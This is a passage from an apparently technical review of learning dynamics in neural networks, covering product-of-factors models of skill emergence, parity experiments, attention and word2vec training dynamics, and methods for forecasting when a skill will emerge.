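On a single skill, $N_c = 4$ fitted the results. This is plausible, since the small network described earlier computed the parity of three bits with three hidden units and a constant. Each hidden unit has 37 incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, so four units have 156 parameters.

The same value then gives a prediction for all five skills:

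| Skill | Width at which it first appears | Width at which it is complete | Completion width relative to skill 1 | Learning time or dataset size relative to skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 17 | 20 | 5 | 13.1 |

The predicted spacing is even, unlike the spacing for time and data. A rare skill's parity is no harder to compute than a common one's, so it needs the same four units. Skill frequency affects only the order in which skills emerge. Nam and colleagues report that the prediction fitted the five-skill results, although these varied much more between runs than the results for time or data.

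### Ten hidden units, five skills

At a width of 10, the first two skills take eight units and leave two for the third. The model therefore predicts that skills 1 and 2 are complete, skill 3 is at half strength, and skills 4 and 5 are absent. Nam and colleagues list the skill strengths from ten of their runs at this width. The table gives them as fractions of $S$:

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
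|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight of the runs | 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.52 to 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Second run | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Seventh run | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

(For skill 2 in the first run, the paper prints 4.5, which must be a misprint for a value near 1. The range above leaves it out.)

Eight runs match the predicted pattern, but skill 3 is above half strength in all of them, with an average of 0.71. One likely reason is that real hidden units don't contribute equally. In the three-unit parity network, the first two units and the constant give the correct answer for seven of the eight inputs, which is a skill strength of $0.75S$. So two spare units can supply more than half of a skill.

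In the second run, the network learned skill 4 instead of the more frequent skill 3. Mastering skill 4 instead of skill 3 leaves the total loss only about 0.5 higher, compared with an untrained network's loss of 12.5. Mastering skill 3 instead of skill 1 would leave it about 6 higher, and no run in the table missed skill 1.

The seventh run is a different kind of exception, in which the network missed skill 2 but didn't learn skill 4 or 5 in its place. Under the model, skills 1 and 3 need only eight units, which left two for skill 2. This looks more like a failure of training than a shortage of units, and suggests that Adam doesn't escape every saddle.

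### Does frequency decide which skills get the units?

Nam and colleagues assume that units go to skills in order of frequency. This order comes from the list of pieces, which fixes in advance the functions in a model of each size. The order would minimise the loss if every skill needed the same number of units, but gradient descent doesn't always find the minimum. Units might also go to frequent skills first because those skills develop sooner. The timing experiments make this plausible, although they used a different optimiser.

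The model also assumes that a skill's learning time doesn't depend on model size. The formula for a skill's learning curve doesn't include $N$, so a larger model learns more skills but doesn't learn any of them faster. But later evidence shows that larger language models often learn a given skill earlier.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* derives approximate versions of both assumptions for a network that must learn its own features. The correct output is a sum of many functions, each depending on a different direction in the input. Every example contains all of them, so they differ in strength instead of frequency. The paper proves that a network of $m$ hidden units, trained by stochastic gradient descent from a very small initialization, learns $m$ of these functions, up to logarithmic factors. Each learned function occupies one unit. Once a unit has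 fitted its function, that function no longer contributes to the error, and the other units move towards the remaining functions.

The order in which a model learns functions depends on its random starting weights as well as on each function's strength. In the simplest case, the model next learns the function whose strength multiplied by its squared overlap with an unused unit's starting direction is largest. A function with 80% of another's strength comes first if its squared overlap is more than 25% larger. Nam and colleagues had guessed that favourable starting weights explained why some of their networks learned a rarer skill first, and this theorem shows how that can happen.

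In this result, widening the network makes it more likely that some unit starts close to a given direction, but this shortens the learning time only by a logarithmic factor. The proof requires perpendicular directions, functions hard enough to produce a long plateau, and random Gaussian inputs with far more dimensions than there are functions to learn.

The loss also behaves roughly as the ordering predicts in an experiment in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. The networks had five hidden layers, with ten widths from 8 to 512 units, and learned 504 tasks built from parities. For $\alpha$ values of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, the loss fell as a power of the parameter count, with exponents of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. These fits rest on one run per width, and the paper cautions that a curve of this kind can't establish the mechanism that produced it. Because the parameter count grows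 faster than the width in a network with several hidden layers, the results suggest that each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, but not necessarily a fixed number of hidden units.

If rarer skills need more parameters, the loss falls more slowly as the model grows. When the $k$th skill needs a number of parameters proportional to $k^{\delta}$, the loss falls as the parameter count to the power $-\alpha/(1+\delta)$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the exponent is $-0.4$ instead of $-0.6$.

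### Capacity in language models

Language models show something similar to the frequency ordering when they memorise facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. The smaller models remembered almost none of the biographies, but above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the training data.

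More training didn't make up for a model being too small. When biographies were 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters still had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The multilinear model has the same limit, since a skill never develops if the model lacks its function.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a knapsack problem, in which the most valuable items must be chosen to fit a limited space. An optimal model uses each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. The biographies become worth storing only when they are common enough, or when the model is large enough to have already captured the more valuable patterns in the web text. Like the frequency ordering, this explanation assumes that capacity is allocated optimally, without deriving this from training.

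In a knapsack problem, each skill's value has to be weighed against the number of units it needs. A skill half as frequent as another should emerge first if it needs only a third as many units and reduces the loss by the same amount on each example that uses it. The parity experiments can't test this because all five skills are equally hard to compute.

The biographies also provide evidence against treating training time and model size separately. For models with 70 million parameters, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the biographies' share of the data, as in the multilinear model, until that share dropped to about 40%. As the share fell further, the time grew much faster. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times the value predicted by a power law fitted to larger shares. A skill close to the limit of a model's capacity therefore seems to take longer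 to learn than its frequency alone would suggest.

### When features share units

Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that when this overlap is weak, the model represents the most frequent features, and the loss is well described by the total frequency of the others. As in the multilinear model, the loss then follows a power law in model size only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law.

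With strong superposition, the loss is close to a power law in model size no matter how frequent the features are. A smooth decline in loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the common features and left out the rare ones.

Features may also partly share neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a simple model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The best allocation keeps the most important features largely separate from the others and gives less important ones some separation too. Importance still determines the order, but no sharp line divides features that have neurons from features that don't. In the model of Nam and colleagues, by contrast, at most one skill is partly learned at any model size.

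Both results concern how a network represents features, not how it computes them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists as an open problem how to guarantee that training leads a network to compute more features than it has neurons. There is thus reasonable support for the idea that skills tend to emerge in order of frequency, especially when their frequencies are far apart, but only the theorem for two-layer networks derives something like this ordering from training.

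### Balancing size and training time

When one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful, the multilinear model's loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ with the number of training steps $T$, as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ with dataset size $D$ and as $N^{-\alpha}$ with model size $N$. Nam and colleagues define compute as $C = N \times T$ and ask how best to divide a fixed amount between model size and training steps. A model that is too large contains skills it has no time to learn, while one that is too small stops improving before training ends. The loss is lowest when training lasts just long enough for the model to learn its rarest skill. This takes a number of steps proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$, so $T$ should grow as $N^{\alpha+1}$, and the loss then falls as $C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the best use of ten times as much compute is to train a model about 2.4 times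 as large for about 4.1 times as many steps, which reduces the loss by about 41%. The additive model gives the same four exponents.

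## Networks that must build their own features

The fitted slowdown of 22 allows for the extra time a real network needs to build the parity functions. It doesn't explain why the same slowdown works for all five skills, or why the model still matches the network despite the network's shared hidden units.

### The decoupling conjecture

Nam and colleagues speculate that the parameters behind a frequent skill change much faster than those behind a rare one, so the network builds the features for different skills at different times. If learning one skill barely disturbs the others, they suggest, each skill effectively follows its own equation, as in the multilinear model.

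A short calculation shows how much would follow if they are right. The total loss is the sum of the skill losses weighted by frequency. Suppose that a group of parameters $\theta_k$ affects only skill $k$. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt} = -\eta\,p_k\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}_k}{d\theta_k}.$$

A skill's frequency only changes how fast it is learned, so equally difficult skills with similar starting weights follow the same path as a function of $p_k t$. This holds for any network, with or without a product of parameters, and includes the time spent building features, so one slowdown constant is enough for every skill. The correct spacing of the five emergence times is therefore evidence that the skills are decoupled, but not that each one is a product of two factors.

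The decoupling remains unproved. Nam and colleagues don't show that training divides the hidden units among the skills, or that units already serving a common skill stay fixed while a rarer one develops. They also don't estimate how large the interactions could be.

The joint first escape that Rawal and DeWeese proved for deep networks shows that small starting weights and unequal strengths do not guarantee separate stages, although their theorem doesn't cover parity.

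### Attention as a product of weights

Transformers use attention layers to combine information from different positions in their input. Each attention head has query and key weights, which determine how strongly one position draws on another, and value weights, which determine what information it receives. The head's output depends on the product of all three. Standard transformers also apply a softmax function, which makes the strengths add up to one. Linear attention omits the softmax, which makes the training equations much easier to solve.

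Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained such a layer to do linear regression. Each input contains $N$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$, where $y_n = w\cdot x_n$, and a final $x_q$ whose $y$ the model must predict. The vector $w$ is new and random for every input, so the model has to work out the relationship from the examples it is given. This ability is called in-context learning. In the simplest version, the prediction is

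$$\hat{y} = \sum_i v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n x_n,$$

where $v_i$, $k_i$ and $q_i$ are the value, key and query weights of head $i$. The architecture supplies $\beta$, the correlation between the inputs and the answers. The layer must learn which directions of $\beta$ and $x_q$ to combine, so it builds its own features only in a limited sense.

Theorists often merge the key and query weights into one matrix, which leaves two factors. Zhang and colleagues show that this version is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. If the inputs vary equally in all $D$ directions and the weights start very small, the prediction is $\sigma(t)\,\beta\cdot x_q$. Their formula for $\sigma$ can be rearranged into the familiar logistic curve:

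$$\sigma(t) = \frac{S}{1 + \left(\dfrac{S}{\sigma(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + (1+D)/N}, \qquad \sigma(0) = \frac{w_0^2}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting size of each layer and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The loss has one plateau and one sudden drop, even when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, because a two-layer linear network with a single output has only one mode to learn.

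With separate key and query weights there are three factors, and the loss falls in several steps. Each head comes to specialise in one principal direction of the inputs, meaning an eigenvector of their covariance matrix $\Lambda$. The head's three weights grow to equal size, so its strength is $R = v^3$. For a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the equation that Zhang and colleagues derive for $v$ becomes

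$$\tau\frac{dR}{dt} = 3\lambda^2 R^{4/3}\left(1 - \frac{R}{S_\lambda}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{S_\lambda} = \lambda\left(1 + \frac{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right).$$

This is the equation for a product of three equal factors, so smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau much more than in the merged version. The derivation assumes a pattern in the weights that Zhang and colleagues inferred partly from simulations.

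They tested it with four heads, 31 examples per input and four directions of unequal variance. Their formulas predict:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Relative learning time from the same small start | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 16 | 0.14 |

The loss starts at 1. In six runs from different random weights, the plateaus appeared at the predicted losses, and later plateaus lasted longer. The equation also closely matched the growth of the value weights in the run Zhang and colleagues compared it with. At each plateau, the model did regression using only the directions it had learned so far.

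Heads in a real transformer have many key and query dimensions. In the linear model, all the key-query pairs in a head share one value weight. Once the first pair has developed, that weight is large, so each later pair is a product of only two small factors and begins its rapid growth sooner. With eight directions to learn, training had eight plateaus when each head had one pair, four clear plateaus with two pairs per head, and two with four.

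The plateau disappears when another factor is removed. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) fixes the value weights and trains only a merged key-query matrix. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights, and each component approaches its final value exponentially, as in the additive model.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulations with softmax attention and again found one drop with merged weights and several with separate ones. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in the linear model, and the largest produced a smooth exponential decline. Zhang and colleagues note that the starting weights used in practice often lie between these extremes.

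In models with other trainable layers, attention may start learning late. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that when weights start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, the other weights develop first, over a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the query and key weights stay small. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes a similar delay and treats the other weights as fixed by the time the query and key weights begin to grow, which leaves only the product of these two small factors to train.

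The optimiser also affects when attention heads learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses linear attention trained with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that makes each matrix update equally large in all its directions. All the heads then learn at the same time, even though the model still multiplies three weights.

### Word embeddings and self-supervised learning

The word2vec algorithm gives each word a vector, called an embedding, and trains the vectors so that their dot products reflect which words occur together. The model therefore multiplies the embedding matrix by itself. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada et al., 2025) approximates the word2vec loss for small vectors and solves the resulting training equations exactly.

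In its simplest form, this approximation amounts to fitting the dot products to a target matrix computed from word counts. Each eigenvector of that matrix with a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a separate thing to learn. If the embeddings have size $a$ along it, its strength is $R = a^2$, and with time measured in suitable units,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(\lambda - a^2), \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = 2R(\lambda - R).$$

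This is the logistic equation again, with two factors that are always equal. A larger eigenvalue makes a direction develop sooner and further, whereas a skill's frequency in the multilinear model affects only its timing. Karkada and colleagues report that the approximate model trains much like word2vec and performs similarly on practical tests. The word statistics determine both the features and their timing, so nobody has to supply a list of skills in advance.

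The separate stages depend on the directions having different strengths. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a related model that predicts the next word using freely trainable embeddings. The model learns the main directions at different times under ordinary squared error, but a suitable weighting of the loss makes it learn them all at the same time. Multiplication can produce a plateau for each direction, but it doesn't by itself make the model learn them one after another.

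Self-supervised image models provide another case. They learn from unlabelled pictures by giving two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. One method, Barlow Twins, also pushes the embedding's coordinates to be uncorrelated with each other. Its loss compares a correlation matrix with the identity matrix. For a linear model with weights $W$, that correlation matrix is $W\Gamma W^\top$, where $\Gamma$ records how the two copies' inputs vary together. The weights again multiply themselves. From a small start aligned with the eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, the strength of a direction with eigenvalue $\gamma$ follows

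$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto \gamma R(1 - R).$$

This parallels the multilinear model even more closely, because $\gamma$ sets the speed and every direction that develops reaches the same final strength. *On the stepwise nature of self-supervised learning* (Simon, 2023) describes how the embeddings start collapsed to a point and then spread along one dimension at a time, with a step down in the loss each time. The same pattern appeared in deep convolutional networks trained with three common methods. These experiments confirm the stepwise order, but the logistic formula is exact only for the simplified model.

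### Neurons that turn before they grow

In the multilinear model, training changes only the strength of each feature. A neuron in an ordinary network also has to learn the feature, by turning its incoming weights in a useful direction. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how these changes in strength and direction combine in two-layer networks with small starting weights.

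Their method divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones, which already contribute to the output. During a plateau, the dormant neurons slowly turn towards directions in which they would reduce the error. When one becomes active, it grows quickly and the loss drops. The active neurons then adjust to minimise the loss, and the cycle repeats with the remaining error.

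What is multiplied is a neuron's outgoing weight and its response to the input. Suppose that doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its contribution to the output by $2^m$. For a ReLU neuron $m = 2$, and for one that squares its input $m = 3$. Let $n$ be the overall size of the weights and $U$ the correlation between the remaining error and the output the neuron would have at size 1. While the error stays constant, gradient flow gives, in suitable units of time,

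$$\frac{dn}{dt} = m\,U\,n^{m-1}.$$

With $U$ fixed, this is the equation for the plateau of an $m$-factor product. But $U$ rises as the neuron turns, so the plateau depends on the neuron's starting direction as well as its starting size.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues prove that their description matches gradient flow in diagonal linear networks as the starting weights approach zero. It also reproduces earlier results for fully connected linear networks and linear attention. The example most relevant to feature building is modular addition, in which the answer wraps around like the hours on a clock. Networks of neurons that square their input must discover wave-like functions of the numbers, called Fourier features, and the analysis shows that they learn these from strongest to weakest. A nonlinear network can thus build its own features and still learn them one after another, at least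 on a highly regular task and with very small starting weights.

In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) prove part of this picture for deeper networks. They study saddles at which some neurons are active and the rest have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, the small weights stay small for a long time while their direction settles. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle of the same kind, with more neurons active. They could not prove this last step, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning throughout the training of deep networks as an open problem.

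These results make one part of the decoupling conjecture more plausible, because neurons that are still dormant barely affect the output. They don't show that active neurons leave an earlier skill undisturbed while a later one develops.

### Plateaus caused by searching for a direction

A plateau can also occur when the weights are not small. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so a neuron that starts in a random direction gets very little signal about which way to turn.

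*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) studies this in a single neuron with $N$ inputs, which are mixtures of $K$ hidden features. The neuron has to align its weights with one of these features. The weight vector always has norm 1 and there is no second layer, so neither tiny weights nor a product of layers can cause the delay.

The neuron's progress depends on its overlap $d$ with the nearest feature, which is 0 when the two are perpendicular and 1 when they are aligned. With $N$ inputs and $K$ features, the overlap starts at only about $\sqrt{2\ln K/N}$, or about 0.12 when both are 1,000. The gradient towards the feature is even smaller, because it is proportional to $d^2$ if the feature's distribution is skewed and to $d^3$ if it is symmetric.

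Without noise, the overlap would grow at a rate proportional to one of these powers, as a factor does in a product of three or four factors. But here the number of inputs fixes the small starting value, whereas a product model can start with larger weights.

Noise from individual examples makes the wait longer. Each step also pushes the weights in $N$ random directions, so the learning rate has to be small when the signal is weak. Even with the best learning rate at every moment, the progress per step is proportional to $g^2/(Nd)$, where $g$ is the gradient. The total learning time is therefore

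$$T \propto \int_{d_0} \frac{N d}{g^2}\,dd \propto \begin{cases} N^2/\ln K & \text{if } g \propto d^2,\\[2pt] N^3/(\ln K)^2 & \text{if } g \propto d^3,\end{cases}$$

where $d_0$ is the starting overlap. Brito's simulations of the skewed case, averaged over 100 runs, matched the first of these formulas. When he lined up runs with different numbers of inputs by the time they reached an overlap of 0.75, their curves looked much alike. More inputs mainly lengthened the wait.

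### Plateaus caused by symmetry between neurons

In a network with several neurons, each neuron must also learn a different feature. Saad and Solla analysed this problem in the 1990s by training one small network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. As Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, the student gets stuck when all of its neurons resemble all of the teacher's neurons equally. It escapes because small initial differences between its neurons grow exponentially. With a fixed number of neurons, the time it spends stuck therefore grows only logarithmically as those initial differences get smaller.

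Zhou and colleagues extend the analysis to networks whose width $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. The second layer is fixed and the overall size of the first layer's weights stays constant, so the plateau again doesn't come from small weights. The student first learns the linear part of the teacher's function, in a time proportional to $d$, and then the quadratic part, in a time proportional to $d^2$. Its weights then match the teacher's only up to a rotation, so the student computes the correct quadratic function, but none of its neurons corresponds to a particular teacher neuron.

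Specialisation ends this plateau, as individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons. The signal for it comes from the remaining parts of the activation function. Writing that function as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree (its Hermite expansion), let $r$ be the lowest degree above two that appears. For ReLU, $r = 4$. The overlap $\omega$ between a student neuron and its closest teacher neuron grows at a rate proportional to $\omega^{r-1}/(kd)$ from a starting value of about $\sqrt{\ln k/k}$. At a fixed learning rate, the time to specialise is then proportional to

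$$\frac{k^{1+r/2}}{(\ln k)^{(r-2)/2}}.$$

This formula ignores gradient noise. With a learning rate low enough to control that noise, a more cautious estimate is $k^r/(\ln k)^{r-2}$. In simulations with up to 560 neurons and a fixed learning rate of 0.1, networks with $r$ from 3 to 6 still followed the faster, noise-free formula. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the quadratic part the student has already learned, which filters out some of the noise.

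The next table compares these delays with those of the product models. The last column shows the effect of halving the starting weights from 0.001 in the first two rows, and of doubling the problem size from 100 to 200 in the others, with as many hidden features as inputs.

| Cause of the plateau | Delay grows as | Effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two factors | $\ln(1/w)$ | 1.1 times as long |
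| Product of three factors | $1/w$ | 2 times |
| One neuron, skewed features | $N^2/\ln N$ | 3.5 times |
| One neuron, symmetric features | $N^3/(\ln N)^2$ | 6.0 times |
| Wide network, $r = 3$, no noise | $k^{5/2}/(\ln k)^{1/2}$ | 5.3 times |
| Wide network, $r = 4$, no noise | $k^3/\ln k$ | 7.0 times |

The parity networks probably have both kinds of delay, since they start with small weights and must find the three relevant bits among 32. The multilinear model's learning time doesn't depend on the number of bits, so its fitted slowdown factor of 22 can account for the time spent searching at 32 bits but would probably need refitting at 64.

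The match with five skills can't separate the two causes, because both give the same spacing if the skills are decoupled. Varying the starting weights and the number of irrelevant bits separately would show how much each contributes.

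## Detecting progress before a skill takes off

In a two-factor product model, skill strength grows exponentially during the plateau, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. If the model's assumptions hold, two early measurements are enough to forecast the takeoff.

### Extrapolating from early growth

Suppose that $R/S$ is $10^{-4}$ at step 1,000 and $10^{-3}$ at step 2,000. By then the skill loss has fallen by only 0.2%, but the strength has grown tenfold. In the logistic solution, $R/(S-R)$ keeps growing tenfold every 1,000 steps until the end of training. It is about 1/1,000 at step 2,000 and reaches 1 at half strength, so half strength should come three tenfold increases later, near step 5,000.

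With three equal factors, the same measurements imply a much earlier takeoff. Each factor grows at a rate proportional to its square, so $1/R^{1/3}$ falls linearly. With $S = 1$, it falls from 21.5 at step 1,000 to 10 at step 2,000. At that rate it would reach zero at about step 2,870, which is the estimated takeoff. Under the full equation, the skill reaches half strength at about step 2,790.

The next table extends the comparison to other numbers of factors. Its last column gives the strength each version predicts for a third measurement at step 2,300.

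| Number of factors | What changes in a straight line | Half strength at step | $R/S$ at step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R$ | 770,000 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | $\ln R$ | 5,000 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | $1/R^{1/3}$ | 2,790 | 0.0036 |
| 4 | $1/R^{1/2}$ | 2,450 | 0.0081 |

Two measurements can't show which row applies, but a third can if it is accurate enough to tell 0.0020 from 0.0036. The forecast also assumes that the factors start out equal. If they don't, strength at first grows by a constant amount per step, and an exponential forecast made at that stage predicts takeoff too early. Changes to the training schedule can also delay takeoff. In the two-factor model, halving the learning rate at step 2,000 would double the remaining wait from 3,000 steps to 6,000.

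### How small a strength can a test detect?

Measuring a strength of $10^{-4}S$ is easy in the multilinear model because its output contains only skill functions. An ordinary network also produces output unrelated to the skill. If the typical size of that output is a tenth of $S$, averaging over 20,000 examples, as Nam and colleagues did, leaves a random error of about $0.0007S$, seven times the strength at step 1,000. Reducing the error to a tenth of that strength would take 100 million examples. Even a twofold overestimate of the strength would move the two-factor forecast from step 5,000 to about step 6,300.

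Pass-or-fail scoring has a similar limit. If a model succeeds with probability $P$, it takes about $1/P$ attempts to see one success. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 10,000 attempts in a row. Estimating its success rate to within about 10% takes around a million attempts.

Progress is even harder to detect on tests where guessing sometimes works. With four-option questions, a test needs about 190,000 questions before an improvement in accuracy from 25% to 25.1% is as large as the random error.

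Reading the model's probability for the right answer avoids most of this computation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one pass through the network gives the probability of a particular answer, however small. This works best when there is only one way to write the answer. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that many tasks have several valid solutions, and that a model can produce even the string "123" from different sequences of tokens. In such cases, the probability of one sequence is only a lower limit on the success rate.

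Hu and colleagues therefore use a repeated-sampling method they call PassUntil. The model keeps generating answers until $r$ of them are correct, up to a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 to save computation, which makes the estimates too high on average. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about nine times that rate for $r = 1$ and twice that rate for $r = 2$.

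They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where ordinary scoring gave small models zero, PassUntil found success rates of around $10^{-5}$ that rose steadily with model size. The rates roughly followed

$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\gamma}},$$

where $N$ is the parameter count and $c$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. A plot of $\ln(-\ln P)$ against $\ln N$ is then a straight line, which they extended from the smaller models to the largest. Before training the 2.4-billion-parameter model, they predicted its score on a code-writing test with a deviation of only 0.05%.

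On some tasks, success rates rose faster than this formula allows, so a straight-line forecast would have been too low. The method also works only on tasks where random guessing almost never succeeds. It predicts how larger models will perform, whereas the calculation from early growth predicts performance at later steps in the same training run.

### Hidden progress in parity networks

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* presents evidence that a network on the parity plateau is making progress rather than searching at random. Random searches sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million training runs finished far ahead of the typical run. Networks with the same starting weights also learned at similar times even when they received different examples, so the timing depended mainly on the starting weights.

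The same work tracks the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure grew while loss and accuracy were still flat, and it distinguished a network learning a parity from one training on random answers. The measure works because the slight difference in average gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits adds up in the weights over many steps.

In one simplified network, the hidden progress follows an exact formula. The input bits form $k$ groups of $m$ bits, with one relevant bit in each group. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the $k$ sums together. All weights start at 1, and the loss simply rewards correlation with the right answer. Under gradient flow, only the $k$ relevant weights change, and each follows

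$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}.$$

This is the plateau equation for a product of $k$ factors. The relevant weights grow from the start, but the irrelevant bits mask their effect and keep the error near 50% until $w$ is comparable to $\sqrt{m}$. By the theorem, for $k \geq 3$, the share of training time that remains when the error first falls to 49% is at most of order $m^{1-k/2}$. With 100 bits in each group and constants ignored, this bound is about a tenth for three groups and a hundredth for four. Throughout the plateau, $1/w^{k-2}$ falls linearly with time, so anyone who knew which weights to read could forecast when the plateau will end.

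### Measures built from a known circuit

Researchers can sometimes work out which weights to read by studying the finished network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 on 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it became accurate on the others only after around 10,000 passes through the training set. This is grokking rather than emergence in the sense used here, but progress could be measured the same way in both.

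They found that the finished network represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation. It uses only five frequencies, each corresponding to a different speed of rotation. Removing these five reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from this result. Restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except the five, and it falls as the rotation method becomes more accurate. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only those five frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Both measures changed continuously before test accuracy jumped. The jump came during a later clean-up phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

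These measures explain a takeoff after it has happened, because the researchers had to finish training before they knew which five frequencies to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

### Finetuning as a test of hidden progress

Another way to detect a weak skill is to train a copy of the model on that skill alone, which is a form of finetuning. In the multilinear model, this raises the skill's frequency to 1, so the number of finetuning steps needed to reach half strength is

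$$t_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\ln(S/R - 1)}{2\eta S}.$$

With $S = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.05, a copy starting at a millionth of full strength needs about 28 finetuning steps, and one starting at a thousandth needs about 14. If later checkpoints need fewer steps, the model is therefore making progress on the skill, even if that progress is too small to measure directly. A single checkpoint is less informative, because even a model that has made no progress on the skill eventually learns it during finetuning.

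In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) used finetuning to forecast skills in language models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) groups their method with PassUntil as a way to forecast across model sizes, not within a training run.

### Attention patterns and the plateau

In transformers, a plateau may last until attention heads learn which tokens to attend to. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, credit Gopalani and Hu (2025) with showing that learning this is a major bottleneck on algorithmic tasks with one correct attention pattern. Biasing a model's attention towards that pattern made training much faster.

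Baherwani and colleagues repeated the intervention on a task in which each output bit was the parity of three of the 16 bits in the previous state. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits in sudden jumps. During the jump they examined, two attention heads changed from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern for one output bit. When the researchers biased all the heads towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Most of the plateau therefore came from finding the relevant bits rather than learning to compute their parity.

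They also tested Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. For each skill, they took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the skill and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the earlier model could evidently already use these patterns. In a product model, this corresponds to one factor staying near zero after the others had grown.

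These experiments identify a cause of the delay but give little advance warning. The attention patterns changed at about the same time as the scores, and after step 512 the Pythia checkpoints are up to 1,000 steps apart.

### Forecasting induction

Better warnings are possible when one component of a skill forms before the rest. The main example is induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the model predicts "B". To do this, an attention head in one layer, called a previous-token head, records which token came before each position, and an induction head in a later layer uses these records to find what followed the earlier "A".

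Howe tested whether the previous-token head could forecast induction in 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's rule raised an alarm when a previous-token attention score reached 0.10, a median of 975 steps before the model acquired induction. The models triggered the alarm in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

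Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the 975-step gap. A proportional rule was more reliable, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm across 80 runs with various settings. Product models trained by plain gradient descent also give a proportional rule, because lowering the learning rate or the skill frequency only stretches the learning curve. Howe could not explain why the ratio was 1.19.

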